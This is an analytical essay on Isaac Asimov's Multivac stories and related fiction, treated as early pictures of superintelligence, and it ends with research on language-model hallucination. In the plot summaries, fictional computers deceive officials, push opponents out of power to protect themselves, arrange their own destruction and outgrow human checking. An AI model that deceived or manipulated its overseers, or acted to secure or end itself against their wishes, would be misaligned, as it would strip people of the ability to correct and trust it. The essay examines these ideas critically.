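# Multivac: Isaac Asimov's all-managing computer as an early image of superintelligence

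## What Multivac is and where Asimov got it

Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) was an American science fiction writer who also taught biochemistry. He is best known in this field for his robot stories, which he began in 1939. Multivac is a giant computer in a second, looser group of stories that he published between 1955 and 1983.

Multivac usually belongs to a government and sits deep underground. People ask it questions, at first through trained specialists and in some stories through a terminal at home. Its answers guide economies, elections, police work and science.

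### The name and the machines behind it

Asimov took the name from UNIVAC (Universal Automatic Computer), which the American company Remington Rand sold in the 1950s. He read the name as "uni-vac", meaning one vacuum tube, and so called his own, larger machine Multivac, meaning many. In a 1973 book, quoted in *Univac, Multivac (1955), Microvac (1956) and fictional etymologies* (O'Toole, 2011), he wrote that he "chose to consider" the name that way, as though he were making a pun, but in his 1979 autobiography he described the reading as a mistake. The 1973 passage also expands the acronym as "Universal Analog Computer", although UNIVAC was digital. Asimov may have believed the wrong expansion for a long time, because a character in "The Last Question" (1956) dimly recalls that "ac" once stood for "analog computer".

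UNIVAC I was a mainframe, a single room-sized central computer that a staff of operators ran for everyone else. It weighed more than eight tons, drew 125 kilowatts and had about 6,000 vacuum tubes, sealed glass bulbs that switch or amplify an electric current, as transistors do now. An advertisement in the March 1955 issue of Computers and Automation, an early computer magazine, offered the Univac for routine payroll and inventory work. The first Multivac story, "Question", began on the next page.

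Asimov's Multivac has a billion vacuum tubes. Ptak (2011), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, compared that with the roughly 20,000 in ENIAC, an American computer of the 1940s, and called Multivac the size of 500,000 ENIACs, though a billion divided by 20,000 is 50,000. Ptak also wondered why Asimov stayed with tubes when news of the transistor had been in print since 1948, and guessed that a transistor machine would have spoiled the name. According to Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* (2000), writers of the period commonly imagined colossal computers because the real ones were gigantic, and some had a single machine do the calculating for a whole society.

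### Sixteen stories, no single history

In the two-page story "Question", two technicians, Ben LeLancey and Joe Cialli, take a coffee break inside Multivac, which is half a mile long and holds all the world's knowledge. While nobody is asking it anything, it combines facts at random. LeLancey worries that it is thinking. Cialli answers that a machine is a machine, "whether it's a lever or Multivac", and that random combination is no more thought than a throw of dice. Multivac remarks aloud that George Washington was the father of his country but had no children. Cialli says it merely used "but" to join two facts that seemed to clash. Then Multivac starts to repeat "Who am I", and Cialli lunges for the lever that cuts it off.

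Few readers know the story, because Asimov withdrew it. Its last line was much the same as that of Robert Sherman Townes's "Problem for Emmy" (1952). In an account reproduced on the website Asimov Reviews, Asimov says that he owned an anthology containing Townes's story but did not remember reading it, and that he promised his own would never appear again. He continued to use Multivac in his fiction for almost thirty years.

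| Year | Story | What Multivac does |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | "Question" | Speaks unprompted and asks who it is |
| 1955 | "Franchise" | Questions one citizen and works out the election results |
| 1956 | "The Dead Past" | Guides the controls of a device for viewing the past |
| 1956 | "Someday" | Stays in the background of a tale about a child's storytelling computer |
| 1956 | "The Last Question" | Takes a question about the death of the universe, which its successors inherit |
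| 1956 | "Jokester" | Works out where jokes come from |
| 1958 | "All the Troubles of the World" | Forecasts crimes and plots its own destruction |
| 1959 | "Anniversary" | Helps the survivors of a spaceship wreck through a home terminal |
| 1961 | "The Machine That Won the War" | Gets the credit for a victory, though its operators doctored the data |
| 1962 | "My Son, the Physicist" | Has a minor place in a story about radio contact with Pluto |
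| 1968 | "Key Item" | Refuses to work until someone says "please" |
| 1975 | "The Life and Times of Multivac" | Runs the world after a catastrophe |
| 1975 | "Point of View" | Gives a different answer each time to the same problem |
| 1977 | "True Love" | Runs a program that looks for a programmer's ideal partner |
| 1979 | "It Is Coming" | Deciphers messages from an approaching alien visitor |
| 1983 | "Potential" | Searches human genes for signs of telepathy |

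Counts of the Multivac stories vary. The usual lists leave out "The Dead Past", although a passage from the story on the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Isaac Asimov* page describes researchers queuing for Multivac's help. Fandom, a host of fan-written encyclopedias, counts about twenty stories and tries to arrange them on one timeline, in which production of Multivacs starts in the 1990s after a third world war.

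The stories don't describe one consistent machine. Multivac is five stories high in "Question" and three in "Franchise", but it fills Washington, D.C. in "All the Troubles of the World". In "Question", the first story, it speaks ten languages and any village factory can plug into it. A year later, in "Jokester", society relies on a few geniuses called Grand Masters to know which questions are worth asking. Its character also varies: it is a tool in some stories, while in "Point of View" a boy decides that it makes mistakes because, like a child, it needs time to play. Any claim about Multivac should therefore specify which story it is based on.

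### "The Evitable Conflict"

Asimov had put computers in charge of the world before he invented Multivac. "The Evitable Conflict" first appeared in a magazine in June 1950 and became the last story in his *I, Robot* (1950). It takes place in 2052, when war, famine and unemployment have ended and four computers called the Machines each direct the economy of one region of the Earth.

The Machines have no bodies, but they count as robots, so they obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The other two require it to obey humans and to protect itself, so long as the higher laws allow. No human can check the Machines' workings. A team of mathematicians spent years designing an artificial brain that could help them design a better one. The better brain then helped them design the next, and so on until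 the tenth round produced the Machines.

Then small things go wrong. A steel company produces 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind schedule, and a Spanish mercury mine produces too little. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, fears these may be the first signs of another war. He takes the matter to Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, and tries to find the cause by elimination.

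A fault in the Machines seems impossible, since they correct themselves. One of them, when asked about the steel, replies only that "the matter admits of no explanation". Bad data also looks unlikely, because a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa. The remaining possibility is that people are disobeying the Machines. Several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent taking instructions from a computer. Byerley concludes that they are disobeying to discredit the Machines, and he wants to outlaw the Society.

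Calvin tells him that disobedience cannot work. Each time an executive departs from his instructions, the Machine gains data for estimating how far he will stray next time, and in which direction. It can then adjust its next answer so that his disobedience still leads to the right result. If the Machines can correct for disobedience and errors still happen, the errors must be intentional.

Calvin argues that because the Machines serve everyone at once, the First Law becomes for them "No Machine may harm humanity", or let it come to harm through inaction. Economic disorder harms humanity, and nothing would cause more of it than the loss of the Machines. They must therefore protect themselves first, which they do by easing their enemies out of positions of influence. One Society member loses his iodine plant when the Machine lets a more efficient rival open in the same city without warning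 him, and he ends up with a lesser job at the rival plant. The canal's chief engineer insists that the Machine changed its answer after a cave-in, and resigns. The mining company has to sell. Calvin says that the Machines do each person as little harm as they can.

Nobody in the story confirms any of this. Calvin calls it a guess based on a lifetime's experience with robots, and Byerley objects that she cannot know. No engineer writes the new law either; Calvin infers it from the Machines' job. The law also permits a great deal, since Calvin allows that the best future for humanity might be a pastoral society, a caste system or complete anarchy. She thinks the Machines would lead people there without telling them, because people would resist. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never had one, because climate, war and economic forces always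 determined that future. The comparison is weak because the Machines, unlike bad weather, can study the people who resist them and adjust to defeat them.

### Four terms

In discussions of AI risk, a *superintelligence* is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every kind of thinking. The Machines don't meet this definition. They handle economic data better than people do, but they cannot replace the buyers who grade cotton by feeling a tuft of it. The buyers cannot say what they are feeling for, so nobody can turn their skill into data. The last computer in "The Last Question", which outlives humanity and restarts the universe, fits the definition much better.

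An AI is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend and would not accept. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), for example, a defence computer takes control of the people who built it.

An *oracle* is an AI meant only to answer questions, as Multivac does in "Jokester". A *sovereign* acts in the world on its own judgement. The Machines are nominally oracles. They give answers, officials carry them out, and Byerley points out that a Machine cannot enforce what it recommends. If Calvin is right, they are still sovereigns, because a computer that chooses each answer for its effect on the listener is acting in the world through the people who trust it.

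### Whether Multivac has such a rule

No Multivac story contains a counterpart to Calvin's reworded law. In "Question" the two technicians argue about whether the computer can think, and neither mentions a built-in limit on what it may do. The closest passage comes twenty years later in *The Life and Times of Multivac*, a story Asimov wrote for *The New York Times* that *Creative Computing* reprinted in 1976. A character explains that by Multivac's "own sense of ethics" nothing must stand in the way of human happiness, and that nothing could add more to that happiness than accepting Multivac.

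This is again one character's account of a computer's motives. The ethic also differs from the First Law, which prohibits harm, because it makes happiness the goal and Multivac's own rule the best means to it. The ethic is Multivac's "own", and nothing in the passage suggests that a designer put it there.

The Multivac stories leave open whether the Three Laws bind Multivac. Readers who suppose they do are probably carrying the laws over from the robot stories. Asimov made that easy by reprinting the Multivac story "Point of View" in *The Complete Robot* (1982), and the fan timeline makes it easier by placing Multivac at the start of the robot era.

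### Asimov on dangerous machines

Asimov often said that he disliked stories in which machines turn on their makers. In his introduction to *The Complete Robot*, he recalls that the robot stories of his youth fell into two classes, "Robot-as-Menace" and the much smaller "Robot-as-Pathos", and that the menace stories soon "palled dreadfully". In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, he complains of one endlessly repeated plot, in which people build a robot and it destroys them. He blamed the influence of *Frankenstein* and of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), and he called the unreasoning fear of robots behind such stories the "Frankenstein complex". He wrote that his own robots were to be "servants, friends and allies of humanity".

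Asimov also argued that people who make dangerous things think about the danger, which is why knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves. Robots are manufactured too, and the Three Laws are their safety valve. Clarke (1993), examining the stories as an engineering thought experiment, likewise found that Asimov treated robotics as something to exploit and manage, whereas earlier writers had feared it.

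The argument assumes that the designers know in advance what can go wrong. "The Evitable Conflict" casts doubt on that assumption, because the Machines' safety device gives them a reason to deceive people once it applies to humanity as a whole. Multivac poses a more basic problem, since Asimov never says what its safety device is.

### What critics made of Multivac

The critic who did most to establish Multivac's standing was Patricia Warrick (1925–2023), an American academic. Her book *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980) drew on 225 stories about computers and robots from 1930 to 1977. She held that Multivac defined the fictional computer of its period, much as Asimov's robots set the pattern for thinking machines in fiction. Fryers and Harmes (2026), in *Cybernetic Imaginations*, still call the book a landmark survey. Its focus favours her conclusion, though, because the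 study concentrates on Asimov, as SF Encyclopedia's entry *Warrick, Patricia S* notes. She also later edited an anthology with him.

Other critics disagree about the computer stories. Don D'Ammassa, in his encyclopedia of science fiction, called Multivac the direct ancestor of HAL 9000, the murderous shipboard computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem thought most English-language fiction about robots was facile, but made an exception for the central idea of "The Evitable Conflict". Franklin ranks Asimov as by far the most influential writer on computers as robots, but never mentions Multivac. His examples of a single machine that runs a society include two earlier than Multivac: the global machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), which makes every decision until it breaks down, and EPICAC XIV in Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), whose name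 is another play on ENIAC and UNIVAC.

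## Multivac as government: four stories

Asimov first gave Multivac political power in "Franchise", which appeared in the magazine *If* in August 1955, five months after "Question". In three later stories it polices the world, gets the credit for winning a war, and looks after the last few million people on Earth. Its power and people's ability to resist it vary greatly from story to story.

### "Franchise" (1955)

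The story is set in 2008, when Americans no longer vote. Multivac already has most of the information it needs to decide every national, state and local election. It gets the rest by questioning the citizen it picks as the most representative in the country. This year it picks Norman Muller, who works in a department store in Bloomington, Indiana.

The law requires Muller to accept. He dreads the job because people will blame him if the new government turns out badly. On election day, technicians attach instruments to his body to record how strongly he reacts as Multivac asks him about things like the price of eggs. Multivac then computes the winner of every office. Muller ends the day proud that, through him, the nation has exercised its "free, untrammeled franchise".

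His father-in-law, who remembers real elections, explains to his granddaughter how the change came about. The first machines compared early returns with past votes from the same places and worked out the final result. As the machines grew, they needed fewer and fewer votes, until Multivac needed only one voter.

The first step in that history actually took place on the night of 4 November 1952, when the American television network CBS used a UNIVAC to forecast the presidential election. With about 3.4 million votes in, less than 6 per cent of the eventual total, the computer predicted 438 electoral votes for Dwight Eisenhower and 93 for Adlai Stevenson. Polls had pointed to a close race, so the forecast looked absurd, and viewers did not hear of it until late that night. Eisenhower won by 442 to 89.

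One voter cannot do the same job as 3.4 million. The margin of error in a random poll of n people is roughly 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points for a thousand people and 100 points for one, so Muller is useless as a sample.

Muller's answers could still help if Multivac has enough data to show exactly how his opinions usually differ from everyone else's. If he has become gloomier since the last update, Multivac might infer that the whole country has, and by how much. This works only if a mood spreads evenly. Higher egg prices, for example, annoy shoppers but please poultry farmers, and no single person's reaction will show both effects. Even with an evenly spread mood, a hundred people like Muller would be better than one, because their individual quirks would tend to cancel out and the error would shrink to about a tenth. To establish that Muller is typical, Multivac must also already have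 a great deal of data about everyone else, which reduces how much his answers can add.

Nobody in "Franchise" could find out whether Multivac's method works, because there is no vote count to check its forecasts against. In 1952, the count showed that UNIVAC's figure for Eisenhower was four electoral votes too low. Multivac's forecasts would probably also get worse over time, since they depend on comparison with past votes and nobody is casting new ones. The government could check them by holding a real vote in a few towns or having Multivac question a second citizen, but Asimov's characters do neither. Even if the forecasts were perfect, Muller's fellow citizens would still have lost the power to vote out the people who control the computers.

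The American economist Tyler Cowen retells the plot of "Franchise" near the start of "The Robots Are Here", an essay in *Politico Magazine*. He reproduced the passage on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013). On his reading, Muller supplies real information, because Multivac cannot measure some social influences. Cowen also writes that Multivac estimates which candidate will win. That wording fits UNIVAC better, since in "Franchise" there is no separate vote and Multivac's estimate decides the result.

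A 2014 article on voting advice websites for Democratic Audit, a British research group, referred to the story. These sites compare a user's opinions with the parties' positions and suggest a match. The user still decides how to vote, and according to the article's title, voters "do not follow the guidance blindly". People in Muller's country have no chance to choose something else after hearing the computer's answer.

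### "All the Troubles of the World" (1958)

In Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World*, Multivac is the size of a city because, as he recalled in *Robot Dreams*, he could imagine a larger computer only by adding more vacuum tubes.

This Multivac directs the world's economy and keeps facts on four billion people. Every day it predicts what they will do the next day and sends the Central Board of Corrections a list of likely crimes, each with a probability, so that officers can prevent them. People have learned that they cannot outwit it, and most have stopped planning serious crimes. Bernard Gulliman, the Board's chairman, hopes to be the first to finish his one-year term without a murder anywhere on Earth. But one day's list still includes at least two thousand wife-beatings, and Gulliman expects perhaps 30 per cent of them to happen anyway.

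At eighteen everyone fills in forms about their "innermost thoughts" and "most secret deeds". An official warns the new adults that lying won't work, because false answers won't fit the pattern of the rest. In return for this information, anyone can go to a Multivac station, type in a personal problem and get the best available answer within minutes. The question also goes into that person's file. The law forbids arresting someone who is only planning a crime, but when Joseph Manners of Baltimore points this out to a Corrections officer, the officer arrests him anyway.

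Multivac has linked Manners to a crime so grave that two officials, Ali Othman and Rafe Leemy, keep it off Gulliman's list. They fear a politician would panic and interfere. They try to prevent the crime themselves, while Multivac keeps updating the odds of it happening.

| What the officials do | Probability of the crime |
|---|---|
| Receive the report and decide only to watch Manners | 12.3% |
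| Watch him, then put him under house arrest | 17.3% |
| Take him into custody and probe his mind | 22.4% |
| Realise that the report concerns his son, and order a search | 19.6% |
| Trace the son and send officers to catch him | Under 4% |

The crime is the destruction of Multivac, and Multivac planned it. Manners has a sixteen-year-old son, Ben, who looks exactly like a messenger working for a Dr. Trumbull at the computer's headquarters. Multivac accuses the father, and the Board has him arrested. The officers at the house have no orders about the rest of the family, so they let Ben leave.

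That same day Ben attended his older brother's adulthood ceremony, where he heard that Multivac helps anyone who asks. He goes to the Baltimore station and types a question about how to help his father. The answer, printed on a long card, tells him to take the expressway to Washington, get past the guards by saying he has a message for Dr. Trumbull, and pull down a small lever when a certain spot lights up red. Ben cannot see what this has to do with his father, but he trusts Multivac completely and sets off at a run. Two men seize him before he can pull the lever, which would have burned out enough of Multivac's circuits to need a month of repairs.

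Multivac does all this by giving answers. It gives the Board a forecast and Ben a set of directions, and people carry out every physical step.

Its keepers misread the warning partly because Multivac records a minor under his father's name, so a report about Ben looked like a report about Joseph. Both officials knew the rule but forgot it. When the odds rose, Leemy suggested that hidden accomplices were hurrying to strike. Othman objected that accomplices would scatter, but he had no better theory.

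The officials also mistakenly assumed that the plot in the forecast existed independently of them, as an ordinary criminal's would, when the forecast was part of its cause. Each step against Joseph made Ben more likely to go to Multivac for help, and the rising figures accurately reflected this. The officials responded to each rise with a harsher step, although releasing Joseph would have removed Ben's reason to go.

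Othman works this out afterwards. He says Multivac could not override its instructions to report a danger to itself and to record its reply to Ben, but he expects it to learn to hide facts with practice and eventually to succeed. He thinks its motive is exhaustion, because it has become so complicated that it reacts like a living thing, and it has carried everyone's troubles for fifty years. Gulliman has been planning to have it predict disease as well. To test his theory, Othman asks Multivac something nobody has asked it before, which is what it wants more than anything else. It answers on a card, "I want to die."

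The card confirms that Multivac wants to die, but exhaustion is Othman's explanation for the wish. This Multivac is misaligned, although it shows no hostility to anyone. Its death would still harm people, since Gulliman believes that losing the computer even briefly would bring down the government and the economy.

Asimov later wrote that he took the last line from an old story about a sibyl, an ancient prophetess. He probably meant the story in Petronius's *Satyricon*, a Roman novel of the first century, in which boys ask the Sibyl of Cumae what she wants and she gives the same reply. This borrowing was deliberate, unlike the one that caused trouble over the ending of "Question".

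### "The Machine That Won the War" (1961)

Multivac's authority in this story is almost entirely imaginary. Earth and its allied planets have just defeated the Denebians, and the public credits Multivac, whose job was to turn reports about the war into recommendations for the commanders. Three of the men responsible for the computer meet in its underground chambers and confess, in the order in which they handled the information.

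John Henderson, the chief programmer, thought the incoming data were unreliable. Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s The Machine That Won the War* (2021) quotes his admission that he juggled them "until they looked right". Max Jablonsky, the chief interpreter, knew that Multivac was not working properly for lack of staff and spare parts, so he corrected its results by intuition. Lamar Swift, the head of the Solar Federation, made the final decisions. He calls what reached him a "manmade interpretation of manmade data". He didn't trust it, so he decided by tossing a coin, and he flips one again at the end of the story.

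Every step from data to decision had therefore failed, and fixing only one would have achieved nothing. A perfect Multivac would still have worked from Henderson's altered figures, and Swift would have ignored even its best advice and relied on the coin. Multivac also seems unable to detect when someone gives it bad data, unlike the Machines of "The Evitable Conflict".

The men kept quiet to protect their positions. According to *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov’s ‘The Machine That Won the War’* (Tearle, 2023), Henderson expected to lose his post if he criticised a machine everyone was relying on to win the war, and Jablonsky reasoned the same way. Both could ignore Multivac as long as they never said so. Each man's private correction hid the problem from the next man, and once the war was won nobody had a reason to look for it.

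Critics differ on what the joke is about. Literariness reads it as a lesson about human arrogance and appetite for risk, with or without machines. Tearle focuses more on the order of the confessions. The first two suggest that human intuition is better than a computer, but Swift's coin then undercuts that conclusion by making chance seem as good as intuition. Tearle adds that a coin and a computer both let a commander avoid responsibility for a hard decision. His reading is more convincing because it explains why Swift has to speak last. The victory doesn't show that any of the three methods was good, since the war happened only once and nobody knows how it would have gone if the men had repaired Multivac and followed its advice.

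### "The Life and Times of Multivac" (1975)

Asimov originally called this story "Mathematical Games" but came to like the title under which *The New York Times* published it. It was the first fiction the newspaper had commissioned. In the collection *The Bicentennial Man and Other Stories* (1976), he recalled that more people told him they had read it in the next few weeks than had told him so about anything else he had written. The introduction reprinted in *Creative Computing* sets the story several centuries in the future so that the question of man versus machine will be "stark and simple".

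Catastrophes have killed almost everyone. Computers saved the rest, directed the recovery and kept improving their own designs until they merged into a single Multivac. It now has no single location. It has nearly a million outlets around the world and millions of robots, and it looks after five million people.

People under Multivac live long, safe and comfortable lives. They can choose any way of life that Multivac does not consider harmful to human happiness, but they need its permission to have children or to take up a life's work. In the Creative Computing text, Multivac allows all talk because talk is "unimportant", and prevents or punishes only acts. A self-appointed Congress of fourteen can therefore complain freely of slavery. When Simon Hines attacks a Multivac outlet, Multivac tries him itself, with no prosecution or defence, and he loses all his work permits for two years.

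The human witness against Hines is Ronald Bakst, a former member of the Congress who is in his nineties and designs mathematical games. His partner, Noreen, leaves him because of this, and the Congress shuns him. Noreen argues that people "live worthlessly now", because Multivac lets them do only work that doesn't matter, and that they could learn to direct the robots themselves, though she doesn't want the old world back. Bakst defends Multivac in reply, pretending to support it.

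Bakst needs Multivac to trust him and then to be distracted. His evidence against Hines helps win its trust. To distract it, he obtains a private interview and asks for help with a problem about combinations of human genes. Multivac objects that a cell has six billion genes with about fifty variants each. The number of combinations is fifty to the power of six billion, which is about ten billion digits long, and Multivac could list only a tiny fraction of them in the lifetime of the universe. Bakst replies that it can skip most of them by building up from the more probable ones.

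Bakst presents the work as a way to breed a more contented humanity. That suits Multivac's ethic of happiness, so it takes on the problem, giving it more and more of its capacity and running the world with what is left. The Congress accuses Bakst of helping to design a race of willing slaves. But he gets his opening by offering Multivac something it wants, after Hines's attack by force had failed completely.

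Bakst then describes a second mathematical game. He says he has proved that any network like Multivac has at least one point where a break can overload other parts, which overload others in turn until everything fails. This is doubtful as a general claim, because designers can build in enough spare capacity to carry the load when any one point fails. Multivac does have such a weak point, in Denver, which it normally guards with electronics and robots. While Multivac is distracted, Bakst walks up and pulls a joint apart, and the computer's soft noise stops.

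Bakst tells the fourteen members of the Congress, who are watching as projected images, that nobody can rebuild Multivac and that he has given them their freedom. None of them answers. In Creative Computing's reprint, the last line is his uncertain question, "Isn't that what you want?"

Their silence may just be shock, since a few minutes earlier they thought Bakst was a traitor. They may also be having to decide for the first time whether they meant what they said, because while Multivac was running they could demand freedom without any risk of getting it. Bakst has made an irreversible choice for them and for the rest of the five million, whom nobody consulted. Whether it was a good choice depends largely on whether Noreen is right that people can manage the farms, mines and factories without Multivac. Asimov ends the story before anyone has to try, with the robots still working in the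 distance.

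## "The Last Question": from Multivac to a machine that restarts the universe

*The Last Question* follows one question for ten trillion years. People ask it first of Multivac and then of increasingly capable successors, the last of which outlives them. The story appeared in November 1956, and of all his stories, Asimov later called it "by far my favorite story." He noticed that readers who asked him about it had usually forgotten the title and were unsure who wrote it, but always remembered the ending.

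### Entropy

The question is about entropy, a measure of disorder. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, does not fall.

A cup of hot coffee, for example, cools until it is only as warm as the room. The lost heat is still in the air, but it has spread out so evenly that nobody can get any work out of it. While the coffee was hotter than the room, the temperature difference could in principle have driven a tiny engine. Reheating the coffee restores that difference, but it uses up energy from somewhere else, such as fuel at a power station, and total entropy rises again.

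Stars are hot and space is cold, and that difference ultimately powers life and machinery. Once the last star has burned out, there is nothing outside the universe to heat it up again. Reversing this would require lowering the entropy of the whole universe, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out.

### Seven scenes

The story opens on 21 May 2061, a week after Earth gave up coal and uranium for sunlight, which an orbiting station collects by a method Multivac worked out. Two of Multivac's technicians, Alexander Adell and Bertram Lupov, hide from the celebrations in its underground chambers with a bottle. Adell says that humanity now has energy forever. Lupov objects that the Sun will last only ten billion years, and that moving to another star won't help because they will all burn out. He compares Adell to a man sheltering from the rain under a tree who plans to move to another when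 the first is wet through. Lupov bets five dollars that nobody can ever reverse the process, and Adell asks Multivac how to reduce the entropy of the universe. It prints "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER". Lupov calls off the bet, and by morning both men have forgotten it.

In the second scene, Jerrodd, his wife and their two small daughters are travelling to a new planet in a ship steered by a computer called a Microvac. He explains entropy by comparing the universe to the girls' toy robot, which ran down. One girl asks why he can't put in a new power unit, as he did for the robot, and he tells her that the stars are the power units. The girls start to cry, so he asks the Microvac how to turn the stars back on. It prints the same reply Multivac gave in the first scene. Jerrodd tells the girls that the Microvac will take care of everything when the time comes, and destroys the slip.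 He has made this up, but it turns out to be true.

The third scene takes place about twenty thousand years after the first. Two immortal men, VJ-23X and MQ-17J, are preparing a report on overcrowding. VJ-23X says that you can't turn smoke and ash back into a tree, and MQ-17J then asks the Galactic AC whether entropy can be reversed. The machine replies that it has insufficient data, and VJ-23X says "See!", as though it had agreed with him.

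By the fourth scene, people's bodies lie in suspension on their planets while their minds wander among the galaxies. One of these minds, Zee Prime, asks the Universal AC where humanity came from and learns that the original Sun has died and become a white dwarf. Upset, he asks how to keep stars from dying. The Universal AC replies that there is "as yet" insufficient data. Zee Prime starts gathering hydrogen to build a small star of his own, though this can only postpone the end.

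In the fifth scene, all human minds have merged into one, which Asimov calls Man. Nearly all the stars are white dwarfs, and crashing a thousand of them together yields only one new star. The Cosmic AC tells Man that it has been collecting data for a hundred billion years and still has too little. When Man asks whether the problem might be insoluble, the machine answers that no problem is insoluble "in all conceivable circumstances", but gives no argument.

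The sixth scene comes after ten trillion years, when the stars have gone out. Human minds fuse one by one with the machine, now called AC. The last mind asks the question again, gets the usual reply and fuses too.

In the seventh scene, AC is alone. It has collected all the data there will ever be, but it has not yet compared every piece with every other. Once it has, it knows how to reverse entropy. It has nobody to tell, so it decides to answer by demonstration. It says "LET THERE BE LIGHT!", the words of God in the Book of Genesis, and there is light. Asimov never explains how the method works.

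Copies of the story differ on what the letters "ac" stand for, which Jerrodd has almost forgotten. Cooperman, in *Insufficient Data for a Meaningful Answer*, quotes an edition that has "analog computer", while copies on two university websites have "automatic computer", which is what the letters meant in UNIVAC. The line therefore supports the idea that Asimov misunderstood UNIVAC's name only if "analog" is the older wording.

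### A universe full in 365 years

The two men in the third scene expect humanity to fill the Galaxy within five years. The human population doubles every ten years, and one of the men, MQ-17J, works out that people will fill a second galaxy a decade later, a thousand galaxies within a century, a million within a thousand years, and the whole known universe within ten thousand.

MQ-17J's figure for a century is right, but his later ones are much too low. A century contains ten doublings, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A thousand years contains 100 doublings, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. He seems to have multiplied by a thousand just once more for the millennium, instead of once for each additional century. Humanity would fill his million galaxies in 200 years. If the universe contains a hundred billion galaxies, the figure VJ-23X gives, humanity would fill them all in about 365 years, and VJ-23X, who is 223,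 could expect to see it happen before he turned 600.

This explains MQ-17J's complaint that the Galactic AC, by preventing old age and death, "has undone all its other solutions". Earlier computers had given people starlight for power and interstellar travel for room. Both were enormous but limited, and a population that keeps doubling soon uses up any limited supply. A second universe as large as the first would last only ten more years.

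MQ-17J also says that energy will run out before space does. Humanity uses two of the thousand units of energy that the Galaxy's stars give off each year. Each new galaxy brings its own stars, so he can be right only if energy use per person also rises. That use would have to grow about 500-fold in 365 years, doubling roughly every forty years. He says that demand is growing faster than the population, but not by how much.

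The Galactic AC's cure for death worked. The trouble came from combining it with a birth rate that neither man proposes to change. By the fourth scene, births have become rare. Asimov doesn't say whether the machine arranged this or people ran out of room.

### How the machine outgrows people

The machines become harder to find and understand with each scene. From the third scene on, they increasingly use hyperspace, a fictional realm outside ordinary space.

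| Scene | Machine | Where it is | What people understand or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multivac | Underground on Earth, miles long | Technicians know its general plan vaguely, feed it data and translate its answers |
| 2 | Microvac | In a rod of metal as long as the family's ship | Its owner knows little except that it steers and answers questions |
| 3 | Galactic AC | On a small world of its own, a thousand feet across | People consult it through a pocket device, and MQ-17J has never seen it |
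| 4 | Universal AC | Mostly in hyperspace, with a two-foot globe in ordinary space | Nobody helps to build it or can imagine its full form |
| 5 | Cosmic AC | Entirely in hyperspace | Man cannot grasp its size or nature, and follows its directions for saving energy |
| 6 | AC | In hyperspace | The last human minds become part of it |
| 7 | AC | In hyperspace, after space and time have ended | Nobody is left |

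In the first scene, people have already lost the ability to check Multivac. It corrects itself because "nothing human could adjust and correct it quickly enough or even adequately enough". People lost this ability because the machine became too complicated for its technicians, not because of a revolt or takeover. The technicians are happy to share the credit for its work.

Later the machines also take over their own design. Each Universal AC spends a million years or more gathering the data to build a better one, which then absorbs its knowledge and individuality. This is self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself or designs a more capable successor. It goes much further than in "The Evitable Conflict", where human mathematicians took part in designing the Machines. By the end, AC easily counts as a superintelligence. Asimov writes that Multivac was far less to AC than a single man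 was to Man.

The story never explains why the machines continue to care for people. When the original Sun died, the people on its planets survived because a new world was ready for their bodies in time, and in the fifth scene perfect robots look after human bodies. But no character mentions the Three Laws or any other built-in limit, and the technicians of 2061 understood Multivac too poorly to check for one.

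Whatever made Multivac helpful also had to survive every change of machine. If each machine lasted a million years, Multivac would have a hundred thousand successors in a hundred billion years. If each successor had a one in ten thousand chance of losing its predecessor's concern for people, and no later machine regained it, the concern would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving all hundred thousand changes. Asimov's machines might have been far more reliable, or able to repair such a loss, but he gives no reason to think so.

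At the end of the story, AC keeps working to answer the question, since AC "might not release his consciousness" until it has done so. This motive doesn't explain why AC treats anyone well in the meantime. Writers on AI risk have worried about a machine that would use up everything else to answer a question.

The merging of minds is also hard to judge. Asimov writes that each person lost a separate identity in a way that was "somehow not a loss but a gain". Nobody who has merged confirms this. A few lines later AC has no one to give its answer to, so if those people survive inside it, they are no longer people it could talk to.

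An explanation would have answered Adell's question about how to decrease entropy, but AC decreases entropy instead. The machine is an oracle for most of the story and ends as a sovereign, acting when nobody is left to agree or object.

### "Insufficient data"

Multivac's reply means neither yes nor no, and it is useful only to someone who takes it literally. Lupov does so and calls off the bet, but VJ-23X takes it as a no and Jerrodd tells his children it was a yes.

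In April 2026, a commenter in a Hacker News thread about the story wrote that it would be nice if language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could give an answer like that. Another said they had met people who would rather give a confident wrong answer than none. Language models often do the same, and researchers call these false answers hallucinations.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages of development. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The paper proves that this leads to false statements even when the text contains none, because some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn the way it learns spelling. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays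 wrong.

Later training should remove such errors, but developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Multivac has no such reason to guess, because nobody marks it down for failing to answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. The older model had slightly higher accuracy but was wrong almost three times as often. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one,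 the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

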